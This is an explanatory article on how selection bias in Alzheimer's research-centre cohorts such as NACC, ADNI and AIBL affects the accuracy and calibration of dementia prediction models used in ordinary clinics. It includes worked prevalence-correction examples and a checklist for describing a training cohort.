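# Dementia prediction models trained at Alzheimer's research centres: selection bias and performance in ordinary clinics

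## Dementia diagnosis, research cohorts and what it means for a model to transfer

A dementia prediction model uses facts about a person, such as age, memory-test scores or brain-scan measurements, to estimate the probability that the person has dementia or will develop it. Researchers have trained many of these models on people who joined studies at Alzheimer's research centres in North America, some as volunteers and some on a clinician's referral. These participants differ from patients at ordinary clinics, so a model that performs well on them may perform worse in those clinics. How much worse depends a good deal on how the participants came to enrol.

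### The condition and how clinicians measure it

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking that takes away a person's ability to manage everyday life. Many brain diseases and injuries cause it. The most common is Alzheimer's disease, in which the proteins amyloid and tau build up in the brain. It may contribute to 60–70% of cases, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Dementia* (2026). Dementia can also occur without Alzheimer's disease, since strokes alone can cause it, and a person can have amyloid in the brain for years without symptoms.

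Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact. The Alzheimer's Association estimates in *Mild cognitive impairment (MCI)* that roughly 12–18% of people aged 60 or older have it. The diagnosis depends on a doctor's judgement. When a brain scan or spinal-fluid test also shows abnormal amyloid, the Association calls it MCI due to Alzheimer's disease. Some people with MCI develop dementia, while others remain stable or improve.

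Specialists often grade the severity of dementia with the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, rates six areas of thinking and daily life, and assigns a score from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe dementia). The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) are much shorter tests that take about ten minutes each and are scored out of 30. The MoCA is the harder one. Many models also use a genetic test for APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain.

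Clinicians use some of these measurements to make the diagnosis. If a clinician relied on the CDR to diagnose dementia, a model that takes the CDR as an input already has part of the information that determined the diagnosis. Xia, Duffner and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 138 studies of models that combine at least two kinds of data. When selecting the models that performed well, they excluded any whose inputs included key criteria for the outcome, because the reported performance was probably too high.

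### Diagnosing now and predicting later

A diagnostic model estimates whether a person has the condition today, while a prognostic model estimates whether they will develop it within some period. Most of the literature is prognostic. Of the 138 studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, 89 were designed to predict which people with MCI would progress to Alzheimer's dementia, most often over two to four years, and 26 to classify a person's present stage.

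Papers and product descriptions may use "dementia prediction" to mean either diagnosing current dementia or predicting whether mild cognitive impairment (MCI) will progress to dementia, but a model built for one task cannot be used for the other. Developers train progression models on people who already have an MCI diagnosis, so a general practitioner cannot rely on one to judge whether a forgetful patient has dementia now. A diagnostic model needs only a good clinical assessment from about the same time as the inputs, but a progression model needs years of follow-up, and the outcomes of participants who die or drop out may remain unknown.

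### The research cohorts

Many developers use the same few data sources, in large part because long follow-up is expensive. The US National Institute on Aging funds Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers (ADRCs) at major medical institutions. The programme dates from 1984, according to the Knight ADRC, its centre at Washington University in St. Louis, and each centre has its own research emphasis. Since 2005 the centres have recorded participants' annual visits on common forms, the Uniform Data Set. Trained staff collect the history and test results, and either a panel or a single physician assigns the diagnosis.

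The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools these records. It now collects data from 37 active centres in 25 states and holds records on more than 54,000 people, some with as many as 20 annual visits. Researchers anywhere can obtain the data for free, and more than 1,500 published studies have used them.

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is smaller and measures each person more intensively, with repeated brain scans and blood and spinal-fluid tests. It began in 2004 to validate biomarkers for treatment trials and recruited people similar to the participants in such trials. *ADNI* (Weiner, 2025) reports more than 2,400 participants in the United States and Canada. ADNI also shares its data, and *The informatics of ADNI* (2024) credits its data hub with contributing to more than 5,600 publications.

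These collections offer model builders consistent measurements, careful diagnoses and known outcomes, none of which a clinic's own records reliably contain. This helps explain why 92 of the 138 studies in the review by Xia and colleagues used ADNI. Only about one in ten tested its model on people from another source.

Neither NACC nor ADNI was designed to represent the general population. NACC describes its participants as "a referral-based or volunteer case series" and warns against using them to estimate how common dementia is. ADNI has begun to recruit more widely, and the protocol for its *Together Exploring Aging Minds* (2025) provides for up to 200 people recruited through health centres, community centres and local outreach.

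### Where a patient may come from

Doctors and health systems might use a dementia model in several settings, each with a different mix of people. In the general population, for instance in a screening programme, most people have no cognitive complaint and few have dementia. In primary care, someone has usually noticed a problem, but depression, poor sleep, medication or hearing loss may explain it. Hospital neurology departments see patients whose strokes, Parkinson's disease or epilepsy can also impair thinking. Memory clinics assess people whom another doctor has referred, so MCI and dementia are common there.

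Patients at a research centre resemble those at a memory clinic, but many of the centre's participants without dementia are healthy volunteers, and the share of participants with dementia depends more on recruitment decisions than on who falls ill. A change in this share between settings is called a prevalence shift. A model's accuracy also depends on the make-up of each group, because it is easier to distinguish a person with dementia from a healthy volunteer than from a depressed patient who scores poorly on memory tests. The resulting change in accuracy is called a spectrum effect.

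In *Targeted validation* (2022), Sperrin, Riley and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" without saying for whom. Their example is T-MACS, a model built and tested in Manchester hospitals to detect heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. A London hospital that wants to use T-MACS still needs to test it on London patients, even if the model is unchanged.

### How to measure performance

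Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with dementia than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

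Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives people a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the condition. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. For example, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but would make the risks useless for decisions (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

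Their worked example is a model called ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it reached an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. The main problem was that the predicted risks were too low overall. Their spread was about right, with a calibration slope of 0.93; a slope well below 1 would have meant that high predictions were too high and low ones too low.

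The remaining measures need a threshold, a risk above which the doctor acts. The choice is a medical one: acting at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. At that threshold ADNEX gave these results:

| Measure | Question | ADNEX result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of people with the condition, how many does the model flag? | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Specificity | Of people without it, how many does the model leave unflagged? | 296 of 460 (64%) |
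| Positive predictive value | Of people flagged, how many have the condition? | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Negative predictive value | Of people not flagged, how many are free of it? | 296 of 316 (94%) |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right among people who have the condition and among people who do not. A doctor does not yet know which group a patient belongs to, but does know the model's output, and predictive values give the probability that this output is correct. They also depend on how common the condition is, so a predictive value measured at a research centre does not apply to a general practice, where prevalence differs.

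All of these numbers depend on whose data produced them. In internal validation, researchers test the model on people from the same source as the training data, for example by holding some of them back, to see whether the result is reproducible. In external validation, they use people from another place, period or setting to test transportability, meaning whether performance holds in a different population. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, note that performance is generally lower in external tests. In the review by Xia and colleagues, eight of the eleven dementia model studies that allowed a comparison reported a lower AUC on the external data.

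An external test can still use the wrong population. If a model trained on NACC data does well in ADNI, that is little evidence of how it would do in primary care, because both are research cohorts. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the people in a test and the intended patients the "validation gap". They also conclude that a developer whose large training set already represents the intended patients may not need an external test, provided the internal one is rigorous. Few developers who train on ADRC data for use in ordinary clinics could meet those conditions.

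### Three ways enrolment can depend on the person

*NACC data* (Chan, Xia and Kukull, 2025) defines selection bias as any difference between a quantity in the target population and the same quantity as estimated from the available data. Whether unusual recruitment produces such a difference depends on which factors influenced enrolment.

Some notation makes this exact. Let x stand for a person's features, meaning the model's inputs. Let r(x) be the probability that someone with dementia and features x enrols, divided by the probability that someone without dementia but with the same features enrols. The odds of dementia are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. Bayes' rule then gives:

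odds of dementia given x, among those enrolled = odds of dementia given x, in the population × r(x)

If enrolment depends only on the features, r(x) equals 1 and the risk given the features is unchanged. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, illustrate this with a scatterplot that has lost many of its points on the left-hand side but keeps the same regression line. Machine learning researchers call this situation covariate shift. The risk stays the same only if the model includes the features that drove enrolment, or if those it omits have no further connection with dementia given those it includes. A model may also be poorly estimated for kinds of people who rarely enrolled, and its AUC can change simply because the new patients are more alike, or less alike, than the old ones.

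If enrolment depends only on the outcome, r(x) is the same number for everyone. All the odds are multiplied by it, so the baseline risk is wrong, but odds ratios, which compare the odds between groups, don't change. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, show that the same holds for logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, where only the intercept shifts. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, where they recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. In machine learning, this situation is called prior shift.

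If enrolment depends on both the features and dementia, r(x) can vary from one kind of person to another, and the relations between features and dementia then change as well. They stay the same if the two influences multiply, because r(x) is then constant. When they do change, correcting the baseline does not fix them. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and *Collider scope* explains it as implicitly conditioning on participation, the common effect of two traits.

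Suppose a town has 1,000 cyclists, of whom 10% have bad knees, and 1,000 other residents, of whom 20% do. A survey could reach them in different ways:

| Who answers | Cyclists with bad knees | Others with bad knees | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.44 |
| Bicycle shop's customers: all cyclists, a tenth of the others | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.44 |
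| Knee clinic's contacts: everyone with bad knees, a tenth of the rest | 100 of 190 (53%) | 200 of 280 (71%) | 0.44 |
| The same clinic, but only a quarter of non-cyclists with bad knees answer | 100 of 190 (53%) | 50 of 130 (38%) | 1.78 |

In the last row cycling appears to go with bad knees, though in the town as a whole the opposite is true.

Distortion from selection can be much milder in real data. Chung and Lin used a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults, 88% of whom agreed to let researchers link their insurance records. Smokers' odds of having had a particular bowel examination were 0.69 times those of non-smokers in the full sample, and 0.76 times among those who agreed to the linkage. Because so many people agreed, leaving out the rest could distort the result only slightly. Research centres enrol a tiny fraction of the people who might qualify, so we can't assume the distortion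 in their data is as small.

Chan and colleagues defend NACC data on the grounds that an unrepresentative cohort can still yield sound findings, but they also show how enrolment could bias the results. A memory clinic with a strong interest in psychiatry may attract Alzheimer's patients who are also depressed, which would exaggerate the link between the two conditions. In a community sample, people with both conditions may be the least likely to take part, which would make the link look too weak. Differences in education could also bias a model. NACC reports that its volunteers with normal cognition tend to be highly educated. If its patients with dementia are closer to the general population in education, a model trained on both groups will overstate how strongly less schooling predicts dementia.

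## Finding out who is in the training data

Two developers who both train on NACC data can end up with quite different participants. Rentería, Mobley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representativeness of samples enrolled in Alzheimer's disease research centers* that each centre sets entry rules to suit its own aims and budget, and may change them whenever its grant comes up for renewal. The rules can differ even within one centre, and Chan and colleagues complain that nobody has documented the differences properly. Anyone judging a model therefore has to work out how participants were recruited, using the cohort's documents, studies that compare the cohort with a wider population, and whatever the developer reports about the participants left after data cleaning.

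### How people reach a research centre

Centres find participants through clinicians' referrals, direct contact from patients and relatives, and community recruitment, according to *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3*. Referred patients often have a memory problem that a doctor has already noticed, while volunteers may have no symptoms. Volunteers can sign up for the Wisconsin ADRC's *Research Recruitment Registry* by form or telephone, and staff then match them with a suitable study.

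Across NACC, 58% of participants have at least one parent, sibling or child with cognitive impairment. Some researchers seek such people out. *Associations between air pollution and markers of neuroinflammation* used 795 cognitively healthy people from the Wisconsin centre and a related registry. Recruiters had deliberately favoured people with a parent who had Alzheimer's disease, so that they could see the disease develop in more people. In the sample, 52% had such a parent and 40% carried APOE ε4, a higher share than in the general population. This approach suits a study of causes, but as training data for a prediction model, such a sample would include too many people at high genetic risk.

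Groups of "cognitively normal" participants can also differ in their risk of later decline depending on how they were recruited. Rentería and colleagues cite an earlier study in which healthy participants recruited at a clinic were more likely to develop MCI than those recruited in the community.

NACC's records show only roughly how participants came to the research centres. The variable that researchers use for "provider referral" combines referrals by a person's own doctor or nurse with referrals by the research centre's staff and by investigators on other studies. A high proportion of provider referrals therefore doesn't mean that most participants came from general practice.

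### What keeps people out

Most research-centre studies require a study partner, someone who knows the participant well and can report on their everyday functioning. In a group of older Alzheimer's studies, 67% of participants enrolled with a spouse and 26% with an adult child (Chan, Glover and colleagues, 2026, *Outreach, Recruitment and Engagement Cores of NIA‐designated Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers*). People without a spouse may struggle to find a study partner, particularly if their children work. Even so, 64% of NACC participants are married or living with a partner, close to the 61% in the older US population. NACC's participants are older than that population, and so more likely to be widowed, which may hide part of the requirement's effect.

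The Wisconsin centre also excludes people who don't speak English, because it conducts its research visits only in that language. Spanish is the main language of 0.21% of its participants but more than 4.6% of the state's residents. The centre turns away people with an active major medical or psychiatric illness. It also requires participants to be capable of making their own decisions, which excludes people with advanced dementia. Chan, Glover and colleagues note that many dementia studies exclude people with cerebrovascular disease or psychiatric conditions because these could confuse the results. In an ordinary clinic, these are among the patients for whom help with diagnosis would be most useful.

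Distance from a centre also affects who is in the training data. In 2023 every centre was in a major urban area, and the only one in the Great Plains was in the Kansas City region.

Further losses come after enrolment, because many models need measurements that only some participants have. The Wisconsin ADRC (2025) reports how many of its 1,136 participants had undergone each procedure by March 2025:

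| Procedure | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MRI brain scan | 904 | 80% |
| Lumbar puncture, to collect spinal fluid | 623 | 55% |
| PET scan, which can show amyloid or tau | 337 | 30% |

Some of the others may never have been offered the procedure, but willingness also plays a part. In a survey that Chan, Glover and colleagues describe, groups at higher risk of dementia, such as ethnic minorities and people with less schooling, were less willing than others to be contacted about studies involving lumbar punctures, PET scans or brain donation. They were as willing as others to be contacted about studies with blood tests, MRI or memory tests. Adding PET to a model's inputs may therefore change which people are in the training data, as well as how many.

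Training data for progression models leaves out still more people, because these models need participants who return for follow-up visits. Chan, Glover and colleagues report that groups at higher risk drop out more often. At the Michigan centre, participants with dementia found taking part more burdensome than cognitively healthy participants did, and Black participants found it more burdensome than white participants did.

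### How much the centres differ

Chan and colleagues measured the variation between centres. They used data from the first visits of all 51,984 people who joined between 2005 and 2024 at the 42 past and present centres with at least three years of recruitment. Each centre contributed between 96 and 3,249 people.

| At the first visit | Lowest centre | Highest centre | Trend among new participants |
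|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 18% | 76% | Rising |
| Referred by a provider | 20% | 90% | Rising, with a peak in 2021 |
| High school education or less | 6% | 42% | Falling |
| Close relative with cognitive impairment | 48% | 80% | None detected |
| Under 70 years old | 19% | 78% | Rising |
| Male | 23% | 53% | None detected |
| Spouse as study partner | 29% | 79% | Fluctuating |

All these differences between centres were statistically significant, but with 52,000 people even trivial differences would be, so the size of the ranges is more useful. Fewer than one in five participants were cognitively normal on arrival at one centre, compared with three in four at another. At some centres, more than half of participants had MCI when they were recruited. White people made up 65–95% of participants at all but two centres, where they made up 12% and 42%.

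The early centres concentrated on older people who already had symptoms. Chan and colleagues suggest that the later shift towards younger and healthier participants reflects a growing interest in prevention and early detection. The proportion of participants from ethnic minorities also rose, while the proportion with little schooling fell. The rise in provider referrals is harder to interpret, because NACC changed how it records the referral source in the third version of its forms.

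A model trained on NACC data from 2005–2012 learned from a different mix of people than one trained on recent entrants, even if both papers describe their source in the same words. Chan and colleagues propose treating each centre as a separate study and combining the results, as researchers do with clinical trials. A developer can similarly report a model's performance for each centre. If performance varies widely among centres that use the same forms, there is little reason to expect it to be the same in a clinic that doesn't use them.

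### NACC and the older US population

Rentería and colleagues compared NACC with the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a national survey of Americans over 50. Their NACC sample was 36,639 people aged 60 or older whose first visit was between 2005 and 2021. Their HRS sample was 12,074 people in the same age range from the 2010 round, with answers weighted to represent 52 million Americans living outside nursing homes.

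They expressed each difference as a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (NACC mean − HRS mean) ÷ HRS standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in the population vary. Dividing by it puts age, schooling and illness on one scale. Unlike statistical significance, the result doesn't grow just because the samples are large. Rentería and colleagues called a factor strong if the result was above 0.25 or below −0.25.

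NACC participants, for example, had an average of 14.5 years of education and HRS participants 12.8, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The difference is (14.5 − 12.8) ÷ 3.1 = 0.55, more than twice the threshold. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the mean is the proportion p of people who have it, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Marked depressive symptoms affected 3.6% of the NACC sample and 12.7% of the HRS sample, which gives (0.036 − 0.127) ÷ √(0.127 × 0.873) = −0.27.

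The same calculation on the other published averages gives these results:

| Characteristic | NACC | HRS | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor memory, by the person's own account | 57.7% | 28.4% | 0.65 |
| Years of education | 14.5 | 12.8 | 0.55 |
| Age | 74.2 | 71.5 | 0.31 |
| Marked depressive symptoms | 3.6% | 12.7% | −0.27 |
| Hearing difficulty | 11.9% | 6.1% | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 13.6% | 22.2% | −0.21 |
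| High blood pressure | 53.2% | 61.7% | −0.17 |

Hearing falls just short of the threshold when calculated from these rounded figures, but Rentería and colleagues count it among the strong factors.

About a third of the NACC sample had dementia at the first visit, so its members were bound to be older and to report worse memory. The memory questions also differed, with NACC participants reporting whether their memory had declined and HRS participants rating their current memory. The gap in education is harder to explain, because people with dementia tend to have had less schooling, which should have lowered NACC's average. The low rate of depression is also a concern for using a model in general practice, where depressed patients with memory complaints are common.

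Rentería and colleagues found higher proportions of Black and Latino people in NACC than in the population sample (13.7% compared with 9.7% for Black people, and 8.5% compared with 7.7% for Latino people). They had expected to find too few people from ethnic minorities, which is a frequent criticism of research cohorts. However, they left out Asian and Indigenous Americans, whom NACC represents poorly, and the older population has become more diverse since 2010. Participants also differed from the population within each group. They were older than people of the same group nationally, and this gap was wider for Black and Latino participants than for white participants, as was the shortage of people with depressive symptoms. White participants differed more from the population in education and memory complaints. Reporting only the percentage of Black participants therefore does not show that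 they resemble Black patients elsewhere.

None of these differences alone shows that a model will estimate risk incorrectly. That depends on whether features such as education affected enrolment differently in people with and without dementia, but Rentería and colleagues didn't split their comparison by diagnosis.

### One centre and its state

National averages also don't show how well individual centres have recruited. Ma, Mora Pinzon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of sample characteristics of Wisconsin Alzheimer’s Disease Research Center participants*, compared 930 of the centre's participants with the state's population. Of these participants, 64% were cognitively healthy, 12% had MCI and 21% had dementia.

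The centre had worked hard to recruit Black and American Indian participants, and both groups were over-represented. Among people aged 65 or older, 15.4% of its participants were Black, compared with 3.2% of the state's residents, and 4.9% were American Indian, compared with 0.7%. The centre had made no similar effort to recruit Hispanic and Asian residents, who remained under-represented, and only four Asian Americans took part.

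Participants were also more educated and less likely to live in rural areas than the state's residents. In the older group, 60% of participants had a college degree, compared with 22% of the state's residents, and the true gap is probably wider because the state figure includes graduates of technical schools. About 18.5% lived in rural areas, roughly half the state's share. The targeted groups were similarly unrepresentative. Around half of the American Indian participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 14% of American Indians in the state.

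Participants were also healthier. Half of the older participants had high blood pressure, compared with two thirds of the state's older residents. The entry rules can't explain much of this difference, because the centre turned away few people for severe heart disease. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the tendency of healthier people to volunteer, which a reader would miss by checking only the written exclusions.

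### Australian patients with Alzheimer's dementia

An Australian comparison comes closer to showing which patients are missing. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) began in 2006 and recruited through a media campaign and people's doctors. Its many exclusions included dementia other than Alzheimer's, Parkinson's disease, stroke with symptoms, recent cancer, current depression above a low cut-off, sleep apnoea, and drinking more than two alcoholic drinks a day for women or four for men.

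*A Comparison of an Australian Observational Longitudinal Alzheimer’s Disease Cohort* compared the 591 AIBL participants aged 65 or older who had Alzheimer's dementia with two much larger groups from 2021. The first was everyone of that age who received a subsidised Alzheimer's drug and could be linked to the census. The second was everyone who reported dementia of any kind in the census.

| | AIBL participants (591) | People on Alzheimer's drugs (54,346) | People reporting dementia (164,425) |
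|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 79 | 81 | 83 |
| More than 12 years of education | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Main language other than English | 3% | 20% | 22% |
| Mental health condition | 38% | 22% | 29% |
| Stroke | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The groups differ most in language. Among the model inputs, this would most affect word-based memory tests, on which a person working in a second language may score badly without having dementia. The education gap is modest in comparison with people on medication, though about a quarter of the two larger groups had not stated their education. Getting the drugs requires a specialist to confirm the diagnosis, so these patients were also a selected group. People who only reported dementia in the census were older and less educated, and may be closer to the patients a general practitioner sees.

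The figures on mental health are surprising, because AIBL excluded people with significant depression. The likely explanation is that AIBL participants filled in a questionnaire on 28 separate conditions, whereas the census offered a short list. Some of the conditions may also have appeared after participants joined. Differences in how illness is recorded can also distort comparisons between a cohort and a clinic's records.

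ADNI looks selective by a similar test: its participants are better educated than those of ARIC, a community-based American study of heart disease.

### Which brain diseases the participants have

Two cohorts with the same share of dementia can differ in the diseases causing it, so a model trained on one may miss patients with dementia in the other. Autopsies are the strongest evidence of these differences because they show which diseases were present in the brain, regardless of the diagnosis made in life.

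Gauthreaux, Kukull and colleagues (2023), in *Different cohort, disparate results*, used NACC's records of 7,178 autopsies from 28 centres. They grouped the centres by the proportion of participants with normal cognition at their first visit. Nelson (2023), in *A simple metric to assess the influence of recruitment bias*, reports that eight centres had more than 30% normal, ten had 15–30%, and ten had less than 15%. Centres with few normal participants recruit mainly from clinics, where people arrive already ill, while centres with many resemble community studies, whose members join while healthy and may develop dementia later.

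Where more participants had been healthy at the start, the participants as a group were older, more often female and less likely to carry APOE ε4. Fewer had Lewy body disease or frontotemporal dementia, two less common causes of dementia that affect movement, behaviour or language. More had damage from strokes and diseased blood vessels.

Alzheimer's disease was about equally common in all the groups, but its severity was distributed differently. Pathologists grade the spread of tau tangles through the brain in Braak stages, from 0 (none) to VI (throughout). Clinic-type centres had more people at the lowest and highest stages, and community-type centres had more at stages III and IV. Nelson describes a typical clinic cohort in which a single disease predominates and most people die with severe dementia. In community cohorts, several diseases often occur together.

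A model developed at clinic-type centres was therefore trained on clearer contrasts than ordinary older patients present. These results come from people who agreed to donate their brains, another selected group, so they are better evidence for the direction of the differences than for their exact size. Gauthreaux and colleagues still give good reason to check first what share of participants had normal cognition at entry, which is easy to find in most papers.

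### Efforts to widen recruitment

Every centre has an outreach, recruitment and engagement core, a team that works with local communities to find and keep participants. Staff hold public events, train health workers, produce material in other languages and consult advisory boards of local residents. The Wisconsin team ran 157 outreach and educational events in 2024 and has opened research sites in a Black neighbourhood and on the Oneida reservation. It takes transport into account and recruits through a network of memory clinics that reaches rural areas.

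Chan, Glover and colleagues recommend more flexible rules about study partners, more remote visits and better payment. In one large study, modest payments made people of all incomes and ethnic groups more willing to take part. Chan and colleagues also suggest working more closely with general practitioners, who diagnose many US cases of Alzheimer's disease. US regulators have approved a blood test for use in primary care to rule out the disease in people aged 55 or older, which could help centres find participants who never see a specialist.

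There is less evidence on how well these methods work. Most studies of recruitment deal with race and ethnicity, and Chan, Glover and colleagues call for proper tests of whether the strategies bring in people who are poor, live far away or have other illnesses. Wisconsin's results suggest that outreach can change the mix of participants on the characteristic it targets while leaving other characteristics, such as education, largely unchanged.

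NACC has begun collecting information that would make such gaps easier to see. The fourth version of the Uniform Data Set, launched in 2025, includes questions on transport, financial security, social contact and experience of health care, and translators are working on Spanish and Chinese forms. Models trained on earlier records cannot use these answers, which may be missing for many years of past visits.

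Recent grants will keep recruitment going at some centres. The National Institute on Aging renewed the Florida centre's funding in September 2026 with $22.3 million over five years, according to the University of Florida's *UF-led Alzheimer’s research center awarded $22 million grant* (2026). In October, Boston University's *BU Alzheimer's Disease Research Center Receives $24 Million in Fresh Funding* (2026) announced a five-year renewal for the Boston centre. But unless its developer retrains it, a finished model still reflects the people who had enrolled when the developer downloaded the data.

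### What to extract about a training cohort

Most of the following should be in the model paper, its supplement or the cohort's documentation. Readers can ask the developer for anything that is missing.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Source and dates | Cohort, date of the data download, years in which participants joined |
| Centres | How many, how many people from each, and whether performance varies among them |
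| Route | Shares referred by a clinician, self-referred and recruited in the community; whether "referral" includes research staff |
| Entry rules | Age, language, study partner, capacity to consent, excluded illnesses |
| Deliberate enrichment | Any preference for people with a family history, APOE ε4 or abnormal amyloid |
| Diagnosis at entry | Shares with normal cognition, MCI and dementia, and the causes of the dementia |
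| People without dementia | Whether they were healthy volunteers or patients with complaints that had another explanation |
| Background | Age, sex, education, ethnicity, language and rural residence, separately for people with and without dementia |
| Other health problems | Depression, stroke, diabetes, high blood pressure and hearing loss, with the question or test used |
| Losses | Number enrolled, number with every input the model needs, and number followed to the outcome |
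| Distance from the clinic | Standardised mean differences from the clinic's own patients, using the clinic's standard deviations |

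## Working out how accuracy and predicted risk will change

Readers who know who was in the training data can estimate how well a model will perform in a particular clinic before testing it there. They need the developer's reported sensitivity and specificity, the share of people in the training data who had dementia, and a reasonable guess at that share among the clinic's patients. The estimate can show that a model isn't worth testing locally, but it doesn't replace a local test.

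### Predictive values at a different prevalence

Predictive values follow from sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence p, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − p)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table compares 1,000 people from a research cohort, where 30% have dementia, with 1,000 older patients in a general practice, where 5% do.

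| | Research cohort (30%) | General practice (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Missed | 30 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 32% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.5% | 99.4% |

The model separates people with and without dementia equally well in both places. But the practice has 19 patients without dementia for every one with it, so a false-alarm rate of 10% produces twice as many false alarms as correct detections.

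In the practice, 95% of patients were free of dementia to begin with, so a negative result raises the probability of being free of dementia only slightly, to 99.4% (the negative predictive value), compared with a rise from 70% to 95.5% in the research cohort.

The positive likelihood ratio makes the calculation quicker. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the odds of dementia before the test by 9 gives the odds after a positive result. In the practice, odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, which is again a probability of 32%.

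Many machine learning papers report accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, or the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Both change with prevalence. A rule that labelled every patient in this practice free of dementia would be 95% accurate but would identify no cases.

### Correcting a predicted risk

If a model gives each patient a percentage, that percentage also needs adjusting:

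corrected odds = predicted odds × (prevalence odds in the clinic ÷ prevalence odds in the training data)

Suppose a model trained where 30% of people had dementia predicts a 70% risk for a patient in a practice where 5% have it. The predicted odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33. The prevalence odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 in the practice and 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429 in the training data, a ratio of 0.123. The corrected odds are therefore 2.33 × 0.123 = 0.287, which gives a risk of 0.287 ÷ 1.287, or about 22%. In a logistic regression, the same correction adds the natural logarithm of 0.123, which is −2.1, to the intercept.

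The correction leaves the AUC unchanged, but it changes which patients a doctor should act on. A practice that wants to act at a true risk of 10% would have to set its threshold at 47.5% on the uncorrected scale. If it used 10% on that scale, it would act on patients with a true risk of little more than 1%.

The training prevalence in the formula is the share of people with dementia in the data used to train the algorithm, which may differ from the share in the cohort. Developers often balance the training data by duplicating people with dementia or discarding some of those without it. If the model was trained on equal numbers and nobody recalibrated it afterwards, the training prevalence is 50%, and the formula lowers the patient's predicted risk from 70% to 11%.

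Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested models without such a correction. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks, assuming that classes would be balanced in the calibration and test data, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the class proportions moved away from those used in development, and thresholds chosen on development data were no longer the best. F1 scores differed from the development results by as much as 0.46.

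Refitting the outputs with weights based on the new prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. It also reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 25%. Temperature scaling, a popular adjustment that divides all raw outputs by one number, did not solve the problem because it cannot shift predictions towards one class. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. Some dementia researchers do report calibration under a prevalence shift, including Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) in *AdaptAD*.

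In their experiments, Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by sampling from each class, so people with a given disease were of the same kind before and after the shift. This helps the correction work, but real clinics lack this feature. The results are good evidence that the correction works under that condition, but they can't show that the condition holds for dementia.

### When one correction does not fit everyone

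The correction is exact if enrolment depended only on whether a person had dementia. In that case, r(x) is the same for everyone, and the correction divides everyone's odds by it. In the example, r(x) is 0.429 ÷ 0.053, or about 8.

Suppose instead that healthy people with a family history of dementia are four times as likely to volunteer as other healthy people, but that family history does not affect enrolment among people with dementia. If a third of healthy people have a family history, r(x) is about 4 for people with one and 16 for people without. A patient with a predicted risk of 70% then has a true risk of about 36% with a family history and about 13% without one. The standard correction would give 22% in both cases.

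The correction can also adjust for a difference the model has already taken into account. If a clinic has less dementia only because its patients are younger, a model that uses age already gives them lower risks, and the correction would lower those risks a second time. Godau and colleagues therefore require that the disease cause the model's inputs. Dementia can cause a low test score or a shrunken hippocampus, the brain structure most closely tied to memory, but it does not cause a person's age or years of schooling. Many dementia models combine both kinds of input, so they meet this condition only in part.

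### Milder cases and less healthy controls

The predictive values above depend on sensitivity and specificity staying at 90% in the practice, which they probably won't. Suppose a model detects 95% of moderate cases of dementia and 60% of mild ones. If 60% of cases are moderate and the rest mild, its sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. If only 20% are moderate, its sensitivity falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, even though it detects the same proportion of cases at each level of severity.

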